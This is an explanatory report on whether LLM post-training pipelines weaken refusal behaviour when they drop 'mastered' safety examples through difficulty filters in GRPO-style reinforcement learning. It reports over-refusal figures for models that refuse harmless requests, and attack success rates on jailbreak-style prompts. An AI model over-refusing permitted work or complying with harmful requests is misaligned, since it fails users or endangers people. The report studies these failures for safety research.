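# Do safety behaviours decay when their training examples are dropped as too easy?

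## What does it mean for a safety example to be too easy to keep?

Developers build a chatbot by first training a language model to predict text and then, in post-training, teaching it to follow instructions, reason and behave safely. In this report, safety behaviours are trained response patterns such as refusing harmful requests, answering harmless ones, or admitting ignorance. Post-training is expensive, so developers often discard examples that the model already handles and use the computing time on examples it can still learn from. It is an open question whether this also removes the examples that keep safety behaviours stable while the model learns other things.

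A plainly harmful training prompt might ask for instructions to build a pipe bomb. The training software samples eight responses from the model, called rollouts, which together form a rollout group. A judge, usually another language model, classifies all eight as refusals. The pass rate is the share of rollouts that the judge accepts as correct or, for a safety prompt, as safe, so this prompt scores 8 out of 8. It is now a mastered example, and a difficulty filter (a rule that drops or down-weights examples whose pass rate is too high or too low) removes it from the pool. Training continues on mathematics and code and never returns to this prompt.

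In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement learning method, each rollout's score depends on its reward minus the average reward of its group. If all eight rollouts for a safety example are refusals that earn a reward of 1, the average is also 1 and every rollout scores 0. A score of 0 doesn't push the model in any direction, so the computing time for those rollouts is wasted, which is the case for dropping the example. *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) counts a reasoning prompt as mastered at a given training step if all its rollouts at that step are correct. The same definition can be applied to refusals by replacing "correct" with "safe". Because it covers only one step, a prompt that is mastered at that step may not be mastered at a later one.

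Reflection, a company that releases open models, reports in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that it drops safety tasks from reinforcement learning if the model already handles them reliably, which leaves the training budget for unsolved cases. It calls a task too easy when all or most of the rollouts in a group earn full reward. Other pipelines use different cut-offs. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) sets the cut-off for reasoning tasks at 15 correct answers out of 16 from a weak model. *DT-Guard* (2026), a recipe for training a safety classifier, skips a sample if three out of three predictions are correct.

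Eight refusals in eight tries are limited evidence that a model has mastered a prompt, because a model that complies once in twenty tries would still refuse all eight times about two times in three. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (Gupta, Shah and Zhang, 2026) sampled 64 rollouts from Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct for each of 5,000 adversarial prompts, which are harmful requests presented as role-play or hypotheticals. Three judge models voted on whether each rollout was harmful. The paper left 2,607 prompts out of training because none of their 64 rollouts was harmful. Several hundred others had exactly one harmful rollout. For a prompt like that, a random sample of eight of the 64 rollouts would miss the harmful one seven times in eight, and the prompt would wrongly be counted as mastered.

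### Where safety examples enter post-training

Post-training often has three stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate answers, including refusals, that a person or another model wrote. In preference training, it learns to favour the better of two answers to the same prompt, often by direct preference optimisation (DPO). In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, called rollouts, and a reward determines which ones to reinforce. If a program scores each answer right or wrong, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Only reinforcement learning requires rollouts, but developers can also use them to choose data for the other stages, as Gupta and colleagues did for SFT.

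*Olmo 3* (2025) gives the Allen Institute for AI's full recipe for its open models. For the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, three safety datasets supplied 89,642 of about 2.27 million SFT prompts (4%) and 11,881 of the 200,000 preference prompts (6%). The reinforcement learning set has about 105,000 prompts in mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat, but no safety category. A few safety prompts may be included in the chat data, part of which comes from an older mix that contained some.

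Reflection instead keeps safety data in training through the reinforcement learning stage. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, it trains one version of the model for capability and another for safety and alignment, then merges them by distillation, training a model to match their outputs. Safety examples make up 1.6% of the alignment version's SFT data and a fixed 5% of its reinforcement learning mixture, with five harmful tasks for every harmless one.

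Including safety data in a training stage does not guarantee a safer model. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, gave two sets of harmful requests to the released Olmo 3 checkpoints and had a judge model label the answers. On one set, SORRY-Bench, the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model answered unsafely 8.9% of the time after SFT. The rate rose in preference training, which included safety prompts, then fell to 7.6% in reinforcement learning, which had no safety category. On the other set, AILuminate, the final rate was slightly higher than after SFT (15.3% against 13.8%). The rise during preference training may have occurred because each preference pair contrasted a strong model's answer with a weak model's, which favoured better reasoning but not necessarily safer answers. Whatever the reason, the SORRY-Bench results fit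 poorly with a simple account in which safety data maintains safety and safety declines without it.

### Forgetting and replay

The general risk is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network gets worse at an old task as it learns a new one, because the new training changes parameters that the old task depended on. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea by treating safety training as the first task and a customer's own data as the second. Refusals can weaken even under benign fine-tuning, which is further training on data that contains nothing harmful. Drift is a narrower term for the change in a model's behaviour on one prompt caused by training on other prompts.

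A standard remedy is replay, which mixes stored examples from earlier training, called the replay buffer, into later training. Alssum and colleagues mixed 250 safety examples with 5,000 grade-school mathematics problems. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) mixed 500 with the 5,000 examples of each new task. They included a harmful prompt only if the starting model already refused it, and a harmless prompt only if the model already answered it. A difficulty filter would probably have removed most of these examples. We can call them maintenance examples, meaning examples that the model already handles and that stay in training so that the behaviour does not slip.

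### Two error rates that need each other

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests that a model fulfils, as scored by a judge. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that it refuses. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado compute both as plain averages:

- ASR = harmful requests with an answer that the judge labels harmful ÷ all harmful requests
- Over-refusal rate = harmless requests with an answer that the judge labels a refusal ÷ all harmless requests

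Their harmful set has 240 requests from HarmBench. One of their harmless sets has 500 requests from OR-Bench-Hard that only look dangerous. Both rates are needed because a model can get an ASR of zero by refusing everything, or avoid over-refusal by answering everything. The figures below, in percent, are for two open models before and after training on three benign tasks (code, German summaries and science questions), averaged over three task orders. In the replay row, the model also trained on written safe answers to the buffer prompts.

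| | Mistral-7B, ASR | Mistral-7B, over-refusal | Llama-3-8B, ASR | Llama-3-8B, over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 52.1 | 13.0 | 5.8 | 72.4 |
| After the three tasks | 69.6 | 3.9 | 38.3 | 11.1 |
| After the tasks with replay | 1.0 | 66.4 | 1.2 | 77.2 |

Benign fine-tuning greatly reduced Llama's over-refusal but multiplied its attack success rate by more than six, so measuring over-refusal alone would make the training look like a large improvement. On Mistral, replay nearly eliminates harmful answers, but the model then refuses two thirds of the harmless requests.

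The same trade-off appears in a full production pipeline. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* records that during reinforcement learning of Beam's alignment version, refusal of harmful requests rose by 8.3% in relative terms while compliance with harmless ones fell by 10.5%. The later merge reversed much of both changes. The finished model refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and answers 81.5% of harmless ones.

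Gupta and colleagues saw a larger swing when they trained Llama only on adversarial prompts that had sometimes succeeded. The attack success rate on one test set fell from 11.5% to 2.1%, while refusal of harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its refusals) rose from 22.4% to 83.8%. That run contained no harmless examples at all, so we can't attribute the rise to the missing easy ones. The result still matters for measuring the damage, because answering harmless requests is also a safety behaviour, and a filter can drop those examples too once the model has mastered them.

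### The hypothesis in five links

The worry about difficulty filters is a chain of five claims:

1. Safety examples become mastered.
2. A filter removes them.
3. Training on other prompts causes drift in the behaviour they taught.
4. Nothing else holds that behaviour in place.
5. No one reviews it in time to catch the slip and repair it.

The filter is at fault only if all five hold, and each can fail on its own.

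The claim that models master easy safety examples is probably the least controversial. About half of the adversarial prompts that Gupta and colleagues tried never worked on Llama, and those were disguised requests, presumably harder to refuse than a bare question about pipe bombs. Early experiments in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) also support this: when reinforcement learning used only harmful prompts, the reward quickly reached its ceiling. Whether the examples are then removed depends on the pipeline, because a filter built for mathematics problems may never be applied to the safety data.

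Drift could be small, or could make the model more cautious. Qin and colleagues found that performance on mastered examples slipped during training, but they studied reasoning problems with checkable answers, so their result applies to refusals only by analogy. Even if drift does occur, the harder safety prompts that survive the filter might counteract it. So might a penalty for moving away from an earlier version of the model, although *Olmo 3* removed that penalty from its reinforcement learning to allow freer updates. A developer who retests old prompts on a schedule can also put the failing ones back before much harm is done. The sections below therefore test each claim separately.

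### Absent, dropped or rare

A model can go a long time without practising an easy refusal for three easily confused reasons. The developer may never have put safety data into a training stage, as in the reinforcement learning of *Olmo 3*. The developer may have included safety data and then dropped some of it because the pass rate was high, as Reflection did with Beam. Or the easy examples may still be in the pool but rarely come up. Qin and colleagues point out that under ordinary sampling a prompt returns only in the next pass through the data, so in a single-pass run it never returns.

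The difference affects how to interpret experiments. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado fine-tuned on tasks alone, with no safety examples of any difficulty, so the rise in ASR shows what can happen when training leaves out the elaborate jailbreaks as well as the pipe-bomb requests. A filter keeps many of the jailbreaks, and training on those may well preserve the easy refusals. Removing all safety data could therefore have a large effect even if dropping only the easy examples has little or none. The fixes also differ. A developer with no safety data has to add some, one with a strict filter can loosen it without collecting new data, and one whose examples come up too seldom only needs to change the schedule.

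Reflection drops the easy safety tasks and also keeps the rest at 5% of the training mixture, so if Beam turned out to handle simple harmful requests poorly, either choice might explain it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* does not include, in its account of safety training, a comparison run that kept the easy tasks.

Isolating the filter's effect requires two training runs with the same amount of safety data, one that includes examples the model has already mastered and one that replaces them with harder examples. Gupta and colleagues come close by comparing the hardest half of their training pool with a random half. But both halves come from the 2,388 prompts that had produced at least one harmful answer and at least one safe one, so neither includes the 2,607 prompts that never produced a harmful answer.

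## Which examples do difficulty filters remove?

Most difficulty filters in reinforcement learning exist because of the way GRPO turns rewards into a training signal. Researchers call the score that GRPO gives each rollout its advantage. *DAPO* (2025), an open training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives the formula:

- advantage = (the rollout's reward − the group's mean reward) ÷ the standard deviation of the group's rewards

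A positive advantage makes a rollout's wording more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely.

Suppose a model answers a question eight times and a program awards 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With four right answers, the mean and standard deviation of the scores are both 0.5, so each right answer gets an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. With seven right answers, the mean is 0.875 and the standard deviation about 0.33, so each right answer gets +0.38 and the single wrong one −2.65. If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every score equals the mean and the standard deviation is 0. The advantage would then be zero divided by zero, so software has to handle this case separately. *Train at the Moving Edge* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) sets the advantage to 0.

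### How much an easy prompt counts

The same formula makes prompts count for less as they become easier, even before any filter acts. If a share p of the rollouts is right, the standard deviation is √(p(1−p)), and each right answer has an advantage of (1−p) ÷ √(p(1−p)). Multiplying this advantage by p gives √(p(1−p)), and the wrong answers give the same total with a minus sign. The whole update for a prompt is therefore the difference between a push towards right answers and a push towards wrong ones, weighted by √(p(1−p)). Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) prove this for rewards of 0 or 1 in *DisCO*. Some recipes, including *Olmo 3*, don't divide by the standard deviation, which makes the weight p(1−p).

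| Pass rate p | Weight with the division | Weight without it | Chance that all 8 rollouts are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.4% |
| 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 43% |
| 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 92% |

These weights are calculated for very large groups. With eight rollouts, a prompt with a 0.99 pass rate usually gives no signal and occasionally a strong one, so its average weight (with the division) falls from 0.10 to about 0.03.

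Researchers disagree about whether GRPO gives easy prompts too little weight or too much. Li and colleagues think it gives them too little. When they removed GRPO's difficulty weighting while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, the share of questions that the model always answered correctly rose faster. *Olmo 3* takes the opposite view and drops GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards because it inflates the advantages on very easy and very hard questions.

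Both descriptions are accurate, but they use different baselines. Training that maximised the average pass rate would give each prompt a weight of p(1−p), since a prompt near the ceiling has little room to improve. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that the division multiplies this weight by about 4.6 at a pass rate of 95%, against 2 at 50%. An easy prompt therefore gets more weight than under plain maximisation, but still less than a prompt of middling difficulty. In relative terms, the weight is steeper without the division. A prompt with a pass rate of 90% then counts for 36% as much as one at 50%, compared with 60% under standard GRPO, although Li and colleagues describe the weight without the division as the less unbalanced of the two.

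Prompts that give no signal can take up much of a training run. In *MCPO*, Liao, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics with the filter off and 16 rollouts per prompt. The share of mastered prompts in each batch kept rising and reached about a quarter.

### Filtering before training

A developer can measure pass rates once and delete the easy examples before reinforcement learning begins. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* describes such an offline filter in detail. A weak model and a strong model each attempt every problem 16 times. The filter then deletes a problem if any of these conditions holds:

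- The weak model gets it right at least 15 times.
- The strong model never gets it right, which often means that the problem is ambiguous or has a wrong answer key.
- The weak model does better than the strong one, which also suggests a wrong answer key.

This filtering, with some stricter rules for mathematics and science, reduced about 210,000 problems to 92,000. The share removed ranged from 24% for code to 89% for science, though not all of the removed problems were easy.

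The same study trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems for 200 steps, with and without the filter. Filtering raised the score on AIME 2024, a hard competition test, from 15.8 to 21.7, but lowered the score on HumanEval, a test of fairly simple programming, from 82.3 to 73.1. HumanEval accuracy dropped sharply after about 100 steps, while the score on a harder programming test barely changed. A developer who tests only the skill being trained could miss such a loss. This is one comparison with no safety test, so it applies to refusals only by analogy.

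The model used to measure difficulty also matters, since a problem that is easy for one model may be hard for another. *LongZero* (2026) uses the model about to be trained, and keeps a question only if that model gives both a right and a wrong answer to it. This filter kept just 13% and 18% of the questions that two models had written for themselves. Deng, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning*, also kept only questions with intermediate pass rates when training agents for mathematics, science, data tables and web search.

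### Filtering during training

*DAPO* instead filters at every training step, a method that it calls dynamic sampling:

1. Take a batch of prompts and sample 16 rollouts for each.
2. Score every rollout.
3. Discard each group in which all the rollouts are right or all are wrong.
4. If the batch is no longer full, take more prompts and repeat.
5. Update the model on the full batch.

Dynamic sampling is meant to keep the number of useful prompts in each batch constant. Otherwise, that number shrinks as the model improves, and the updates become noisier. Adding dynamic sampling to a recipe that already had several other improvements raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024 from 42 to 50. But the benefit may not last through a long run. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that after accuracy peaked at about step 75, dynamic sampling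 held back further improvement compared with training without it.

The cut-off depends on the group size. A prompt with a true pass rate of 95% survives the filter 56% of the time with 16 rollouts, but only 34% with eight. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that using the same group size for every prompt pushes training towards a narrow band of medium difficulty, because very easy and very hard prompts both tend to produce uniform groups.

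Dynamic sampling discards a group of rollouts but keeps the prompt, so the model will answer it again later. If the behaviour has slipped by then, the new group will probably include a failure, and the prompt will count towards training again. An offline filter never retests the prompts it removes. Wu and colleagues offer a compromise that uses past results to predict which prompts are worth sampling and gives easy prompts a small chance of returning. On one 7-billion-parameter model, this reduced the number of rollouts from 13.1 million to 3.9 million and the training time from 198 hours to 86, with similar accuracy, partly by checking easy prompts less often.

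A stricter online filter keeps only prompts whose pass rates fall in a middle band. With a band of 0.25 to 0.75 and eight rollouts, a prompt needs two to six correct answers to stay in the batch. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (Bae, Hong and colleagues, 2025) compared several bands on a 3-billion-parameter model, with 16 rollouts per prompt. The scores below are averages over five mathematics tests.

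| Prompts kept | Average score |
|---|---|
| All | 26.3 |
| All except those always right | 24.2 |
| All except those always wrong | 24.9 |
| Pass rate above 0 and below 1 | 27.3 |
| Between 0.1 and 0.9 | 28.4 |
| Between 0.2 and 0.8 | 29.8 |
| Between 0.3 and 0.7 | 30.1 |
| Between 0.4 and 0.6 | 29.9 |

The band from 0.3 to 0.7 also helped a 7-billion-parameter model, raising its average from 39.6 to 41.8. Learning per update was fastest with the narrowest band, but each batch took many more rollouts to fill. An offline filter with a band of 0.2 to 0.8 did less well on the smaller model. That model scored 28.4 with difficulty labels from a separate 7-billion-parameter model. With labels from the starting model it scored 26.3, no better than with no filter.

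Removing only the examples that the model always got right gave a worse result than using no filter. Chance is at least as likely an explanation as the idea that mastered examples help to maintain a skill. Each AIME problem in this experiment is worth 3.3 points, since there are thirty, and one problem shifts the five-test average by 0.7. Mastered examples have zero advantage whether or not they stay in the batch, so any benefit from keeping them would have to come from another part of the training objective, such as a penalty for moving away from an earlier model.

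Bae and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for the middle band. They state that if training balances reward against a penalty of strength β for moving away from the starting model, the ideal model's distance from the starting model on a prompt with pass rate p is at least p(1−p)/2β², which is largest at p = 0.5. The inequality is wrong as stated, because at p = 0.5 the exact distance is log cosh(1/2β), which is always below the stated minimum of 1/8β². The expression is still a good approximation when the penalty is strong, and a prompt with a pass rate of 1 does leave nothing to gain, as they argue. But their argument treats each prompt in isolation, so it doesn't account for the harm from drift.

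### How reliable are the labels?

Pass rates from a few rollouts are noisy, so a filter run twice on the same model can remove different examples each time. Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, measured this for 1,023 mathematics problems and a 0.5-billion-parameter model. They labelled a problem hard if the model solved it in at most 10% of attempts. They measured the overlap between two sets of hard problems by dividing the number of problems in both sets by the number in either.

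The researchers estimate that, by this measure, two evaluations with eight rollouts per problem would agree at only 0.63, and two with 16 rollouts at 0.73. Agreement of 0.80 would take about 40 rollouts, and 0.90 about 242. These estimates seem sound, since measured agreement was slightly higher than the researchers had predicted in advance for both 40 and 64 rollouts. Most of the disagreement between separately trained models also came from sampling, since testing one model twice produced about 81% as much disagreement.

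These numbers describe hard mathematics problems, so they do not transfer directly to easy refusals. Agreement depends on how many prompts lie close to the cut-off. If a model refuses most blunt requests with near certainty, eight rollouts will label them consistently. Labels are less consistent for requests that it almost always refuses but occasionally answers. If it complied with each of 1,000 requests one time in a hundred, a filter with eight rollouts would label about 920 as mastered and keep about 80 by chance. An offline filter makes this selection once, whereas dynamic sampling repeats it whenever the prompt comes up.

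Noisy labels do not necessarily harm training. Chakma and colleagues compared two versions of their hard set, one that removed 5% of the usable training signal and one that removed 28%. The resulting models differed by less than one point of accuracy, but the experiment was too small to rule out differences of that size.

### Do safety prompts go through these filters?

At least two recent recipes apply a difficulty filter to safety data. As described above, Reflection drops safety tasks that its model already handles reliably. In *Dory1.0-4B*, Fishman, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model from NVIDIA by reinforcement learning on 23 kinds of task, including safety. Before this stage, they sampled eight responses to each candidate prompt from the supervised fine-tuned model. They kept a prompt only if its mean reward was strictly between 0 and 1, and they mention no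 exception for safety.

If that rule is applied unchanged to safety prompts, it removes blunt harmful requests that the model always refuses, plainly harmless ones that it always answers, and jailbreaks that always succeed. It keeps the prompts on which the model sometimes behaves safely and sometimes doesn't. Discarding prompts that a model always fails is a sensible way to remove faulty questions in mathematics, but in safety, such a prompt may expose the model's most serious weakness.

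The size of the effect is unknown. In the final training mixture, Fishman and colleagues group safety with instruction following and other domains in a category that makes up about 17% of the data, so we can't tell from that figure how many safety prompts the filter removed. The share could be large, because about half of the adversarial prompts in Gupta and colleagues' experiment never worked on Llama. But training on the final mixture lasted only 200 steps, which left less time for drift than a long run would.

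*Olmo 3* has a reinforcement learning stage that removes every group with identical rewards and refills the batch, much as *DAPO* does. But that stage has few safety prompts, if any, so the filter probably isn't the cause if the finished model refuses less reliably than it should.

Other NVIDIA recipes include safety data in supervised fine-tuning. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) pairs unsafe prompts with suitable ways of refusing, then uses a classifier to filter out unsafe responses. The classifier checks the quality of the answer, not whether the model already knows it. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) adds an explicit policy for how to respond in different safety-sensitive situations. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) takes 4,000 safety examples from the Nano data, alongside 822,000 examples of tool-use conversations. An easy refusal can therefore stay in the supervised data but be missing from the later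 stage, where most difficulty filtering happens.

Public documents do not always show which examples a developer filtered out. *DAPO* (2025) says that DeepSeek's report on its R1 reasoning model concealed key technical details of training, and describes difficulty reproducing its results. This criticism concerned reinforcement learning for reasoning in general, not safety data. But if outsiders cannot reconstruct how a developer trained a model on mathematics, they are unlikely to work out which refusals it filtered out.

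A developer can also favour hard safety prompts without measuring pass rates. For *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, researchers collected 2,000 harmful prompts for reinforcement learning. They found 800 of these through an automated search for attacks that worked well on their model. The other 1,200 came from existing datasets and probably included many easier requests. Such a search shifts the balance towards hard examples without removing the easy ones.

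### Graded rewards change what counts as mastered

The examples so far have used rewards of 0 or 1. *Self-ReSET* (2026) uses such a reward for safety training, giving a response 1 only if it is safe and, where the request calls for it, helpful. Other safety rewards are graded, so eight good refusals may earn slightly different scores instead of tying.

Suppose a judge scores four of eight refusals 0.98 and the other four 0.99, perhaps because of their tone. The mean is 0.985 and the standard deviation is 0.005, so the advantages are −1 and +1. GRPO would assign the same advantages if four responses were refusals and four were full instructions for a bomb. If it didn't divide by the standard deviation, the advantages would be −0.005 and +0.005, and the difference in tone would hardly matter.

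The prompt therefore still affects training, but its non-zero advantages don't necessarily maintain the refusal. All eight responses refuse, so training makes some refusals more likely and others less likely, with no harmful answer to make less likely. A small bias or random noise in the judge's scores determines which refusals become more likely.

Dividing by the standard deviation can also hide how serious a failure is. Latif and colleagues use a scale from 1 to 5 for how far a response fulfils a harmful request. A clean refusal gets 1, a refusal that leaks a minor risky detail gets 2, and complete instructions get 5. If seven rollouts get 1 and the eighth gets 2, GRPO with this division gives the eighth an advantage of −2.65. The advantage would be the same if the eighth had received 5, because the division cancels the size of the gap. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety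 Alignment* (2026) points out that when every response is unsafe, the least harmful ones can still earn a positive advantage. Its remedy is to add a safe reference answer for the model to learn from.

Whether a filter removes these near-ties depends on its rule. A filter that drops only groups with identical rewards would keep the refusals scored at 0.98 and 0.99. So would the rule for *Dory1.0-4B*, since their mean reward is just below 1. A filter that keeps only groups with mean rewards between 0.25 and 0.75 would remove them.

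Small choices in the reward can restore exact ties. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* gives a response to a harmful prompt the full reward of 1 if its highest harm score is below 0.1. Clear refusals therefore usually tie, and the prompt gives no training signal even if no filter removes it. Harmless prompts are scored on a continuous helpfulness scale, where responses almost never tie exactly. Once the model has learned the easy cases of both kinds, training keeps changing how it answers harmless requests, but the rewards for its clearest refusals no longer counteract those changes.

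## Why would a mastered behaviour slip once it gives no training signal?

A language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so an update that improves its algebra also slightly changes how likely it is to refuse a request for pipe bomb instructions. Whether the refusal gets stronger or weaker depends on the angle between two gradients, one for the algebra and one for the refusal. A gradient lists how fast the loss (the training error) rises as each parameter increases, and training moves the parameters a small distance in the opposite direction.

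Let g_B be the gradient for a batch B, g_x the gradient for an example x outside the batch, and η the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The step changes the parameters by −ηg_B. For a small enough step, this gives the drift on x:

- change in the loss on x ≈ −η × (g_x · g_B)

The dot product g_x · g_B multiplies the two gradients parameter by parameter and adds up the results. Training on B lowers the loss on x if the dot product is positive and raises it if the dot product is negative. Suppose a model has only two parameters, with g_B = (2, −1) and g_x = (1, 3). The dot product is 2 − 3 = −1, so a training step on B with a learning rate of 0.01 raises the loss on x by about 0.01.

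Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) derive the equivalent result for reinforcement learning in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*. Training on one rollout changes the log-probability of a response to another prompt by about the learning rate times the rollout's advantage times the dot product of the two log-probability gradients. A rollout with zero advantage therefore has no effect on other prompts, but training on other prompts still affects the model's answers to that rollout's prompt. *Behavior Injection* (2025) calculates the effect of a whole GRPO group and finds that it depends mainly on the group's accuracy and the gradient overlap.

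### Why a slip can start slowly

If the model already handles x perfectly, the loss on x is at its minimum and g_x is zero, so the formula predicts no drift. Most mastered examples are probably slightly short of perfect, and for those the damage starts small and speeds up. Suppose a model refuses a request 99% of the time, which is odds of 99 to 1, and each update on other prompts cuts those odds by a third. The refusal rate is 98.5% after one update, 93% after five and 63% after ten. Real updates are rarely this large or consistent, but the pattern explains how a behaviour can look stable while its safety margin shrinks.

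In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) assume that a model has fully learned its safety behaviours, so it starts at an optimum. The safety loss then grows with the square of the distance the model moves in a few sensitive directions. Fine-tuning on an unrelated task may start at right angles to those directions, but the curvature of the task's own loss can bend the model's path towards them. The distance moved in the sensitive directions then grows with the square of training time, so the damage grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time. At that rate, doubling a short training run would multiply the damage by 16.

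This result holds only early in training and if the bending is strong enough. In experiments on two small open models, Springer and colleagues confirmed that safety depends on a few directions. Under full fine-tuning, the overlap between weight changes and those directions mostly separated harmful training sets from benign ones. But they did not measure the bending, which would take too much computation, so the fourth-power law remains a prediction.

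### Supervised examples pull back

In supervised fine-tuning, a maintenance example counteracts drift. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which studies over-refusal, breaks the drift formula for the first word of an answer into three factors. One is the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's output scores, which for the usual supervised loss is the gap between the model's probabilities and the target.

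Suppose the correct refusal begins with "I". If the model gives that word a probability of 0.99, the gap from 1 is 0.01 and training on the example has little effect. If training on other data lowers the probability to 0.60, the gap is 0.40 and the example pushes the probability back up forty times as strongly. The correction therefore grows as the behaviour slips.

Even when refusal examples stay in training, the refusal rate can settle below 100%. Suppose other examples lower the log-odds of a refusal by a fixed amount at each step, and the kept refusals raise them in proportion to the gap between the refusal rate and 100%. The rate settles where the two effects cancel. If the upward effect at a refusal rate of zero is twenty times the downward one, they cancel at a refusal rate of 95%. More refusals in the mix would raise this level.

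Another of the three factors measures how similar two examples' gradients are. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) found that this similarity stayed fairly stable while a network learned to recognise handwritten digits. If the same holds for language models, a refusal example kept in the training data would go on supporting similar refusals throughout training. According to the thesis, though, extending the analysis to language models isn't straightforward.

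### GRPO only pulls back after a failure

An all-safe group in GRPO has no such pull, because every advantage is zero, unless the recipe includes a KL penalty, which penalises moving away from a reference model. Verma (2026) points out in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* that this penalty can keep the loss changing even when the reward gives no signal. Filtering out the group then removes its pull towards the reference model. Without a KL penalty, as in *DAPO* and *Olmo 3*, the group would contribute nothing to the update, so filtering it out for one step removes no training signal.

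The filter can still affect the behaviour through the prompts that replace the mastered ones. Suppose a batch has 128 prompts, of which 32 are mastered and 96 give a signal. If the filter replaces the 32, all 128 contribute to the update of the shared parameters. In the gradient averaged over the batch, the part the prompts have in common grows by a third, while the part that varies randomly between them grows by only about 15%. The extra drift is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because AdamW, a common optimiser, rescales updates by the recent size of the gradients.

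Refilling also retests the model on mastered prompts more often. *Composition-RL* (2026) reports a run with dynamic sampling in which only about 3,000 of 12,000 training prompts were still useful at later stages. To fill a batch of 128 at that point, the software must try about 512 prompts, so it gets through the whole pool in about 23 updates, compared with 94 if it used every prompt it drew. Each mastered prompt is therefore retested about four times as often per update. For behaviours that slip slowly, dynamic sampling could well be safer than no filter.

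A filter that permanently deletes prompts, whether offline or online, offers no such protection. If the behaviour slips, the training software never samples the failures on those prompts that would lead to a correction.

### How long a slip can go unseen

Even if a prompt stays in the pool, a small slip may give no training signal, since all eight rollouts in a group can still pass by luck. The last column below gives the average number of groups that the software has to sample before one contains a failure, if the pass rate stays the same.

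| True pass rate | Chance that all 8 rollouts pass | Groups needed to see a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99% | 125 |
| 99% | 92% | 13 |
| 95% | 66% | 3 |
| 80% | 17% | 1.2 |

With 12,000 prompts and batches of 128, collecting thirteen groups for the same prompt would take about 1,200 updates without a filter, or about 300 at the faster rate above. Large slips show up the next time the prompt appears. A 99% pass rate hardly needs repair in mathematics, but a model that answers one in a hundred requests for a pipe bomb has a real safety problem, which a group of eight rollouts will usually miss.

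### Do mastered prompts slip after a single step?

Liao and colleagues tested this in the mathematics run where mastered prompts came to fill a quarter of each batch. After each training step, which had two gradient updates, they retested the updated model on the prompts that the previous version had just answered correctly in all 16 attempts. They did not use these new rollouts for training. Accuracy on these prompts averaged about 95%, with larger swings early in the run.

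Some of this apparent loss of five percentage points in one step may not be real, because prompts chosen for a perfect score include some that passed by luck. A prompt with a stable pass rate of 95% passes 16 of 16 trials 44% of the time. It then counts as mastered, and its next test gives 95% on average even if the model hasn't changed.

How much of the drop luck explains depends on how true pass rates are distributed across prompts. If every rate from 0 to 1 were equally common, prompts that had just passed 16 of 16 would average 17/18, or 94%, on a second test of the same model, which would account for the whole drop. But Liao and colleagues found that most prompts had either very low or very high accuracy, so fewer of the perfect scores would be due to luck. Under a standard U-shaped distribution (a beta distribution with both parameters at 0.5), the second test would average 97%, and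 luck would account for about three of the five points.

Sampling the unchanged model a second time would show how much of the drop comes from selection, because selection alone would explain any shortfall in that sample. The paper describes no such control, but it reports that performance on mastered prompts fell somewhat less when training included a penalty on drift, which suggests that part of the drop was real. However, the penalty also increased the number of mastered prompts, so the two runs may have been tested on different mixes of prompts.

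### What a penalty on drift achieves

The penalty applies only to mastered prompts. It compares each word's probability before and after a gradient step, ignores changes of up to about 1%, and penalizes larger ones. This gives mastered examples the training signal that GRPO doesn't, but only if the filter leaves them in the batch. The penalty also limits how fast the model drifts more than how far. A word whose probability falls by 1% at each of 100 steps ends up at 37% of its original probability without ever incurring the penalty.

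The full method, MCPO, also gives more weight to prompts that the model solves more than half the time. Liao and colleagues tested the two changes separately on an 8-billion-parameter model. The scores are average accuracy in percent on three competition tests.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO, with its filter | 40.0 | 30.8 | 84.4 |
| Extra weight only | 40.4 | 31.7 | 84.1 |
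| Drift penalty only | 44.2 | 33.8 | 86.3 |
| Both | 44.6 | 33.3 | 86.6 |

Nearly all of the gain comes from the penalty. The run that used only the extra weight apparently also kept its mastered prompts in the batch, yet it did about as well as DAPO, which filtered them out. This fits the idea that a mastered prompt contributes nothing to GRPO training unless something gives it a gradient.

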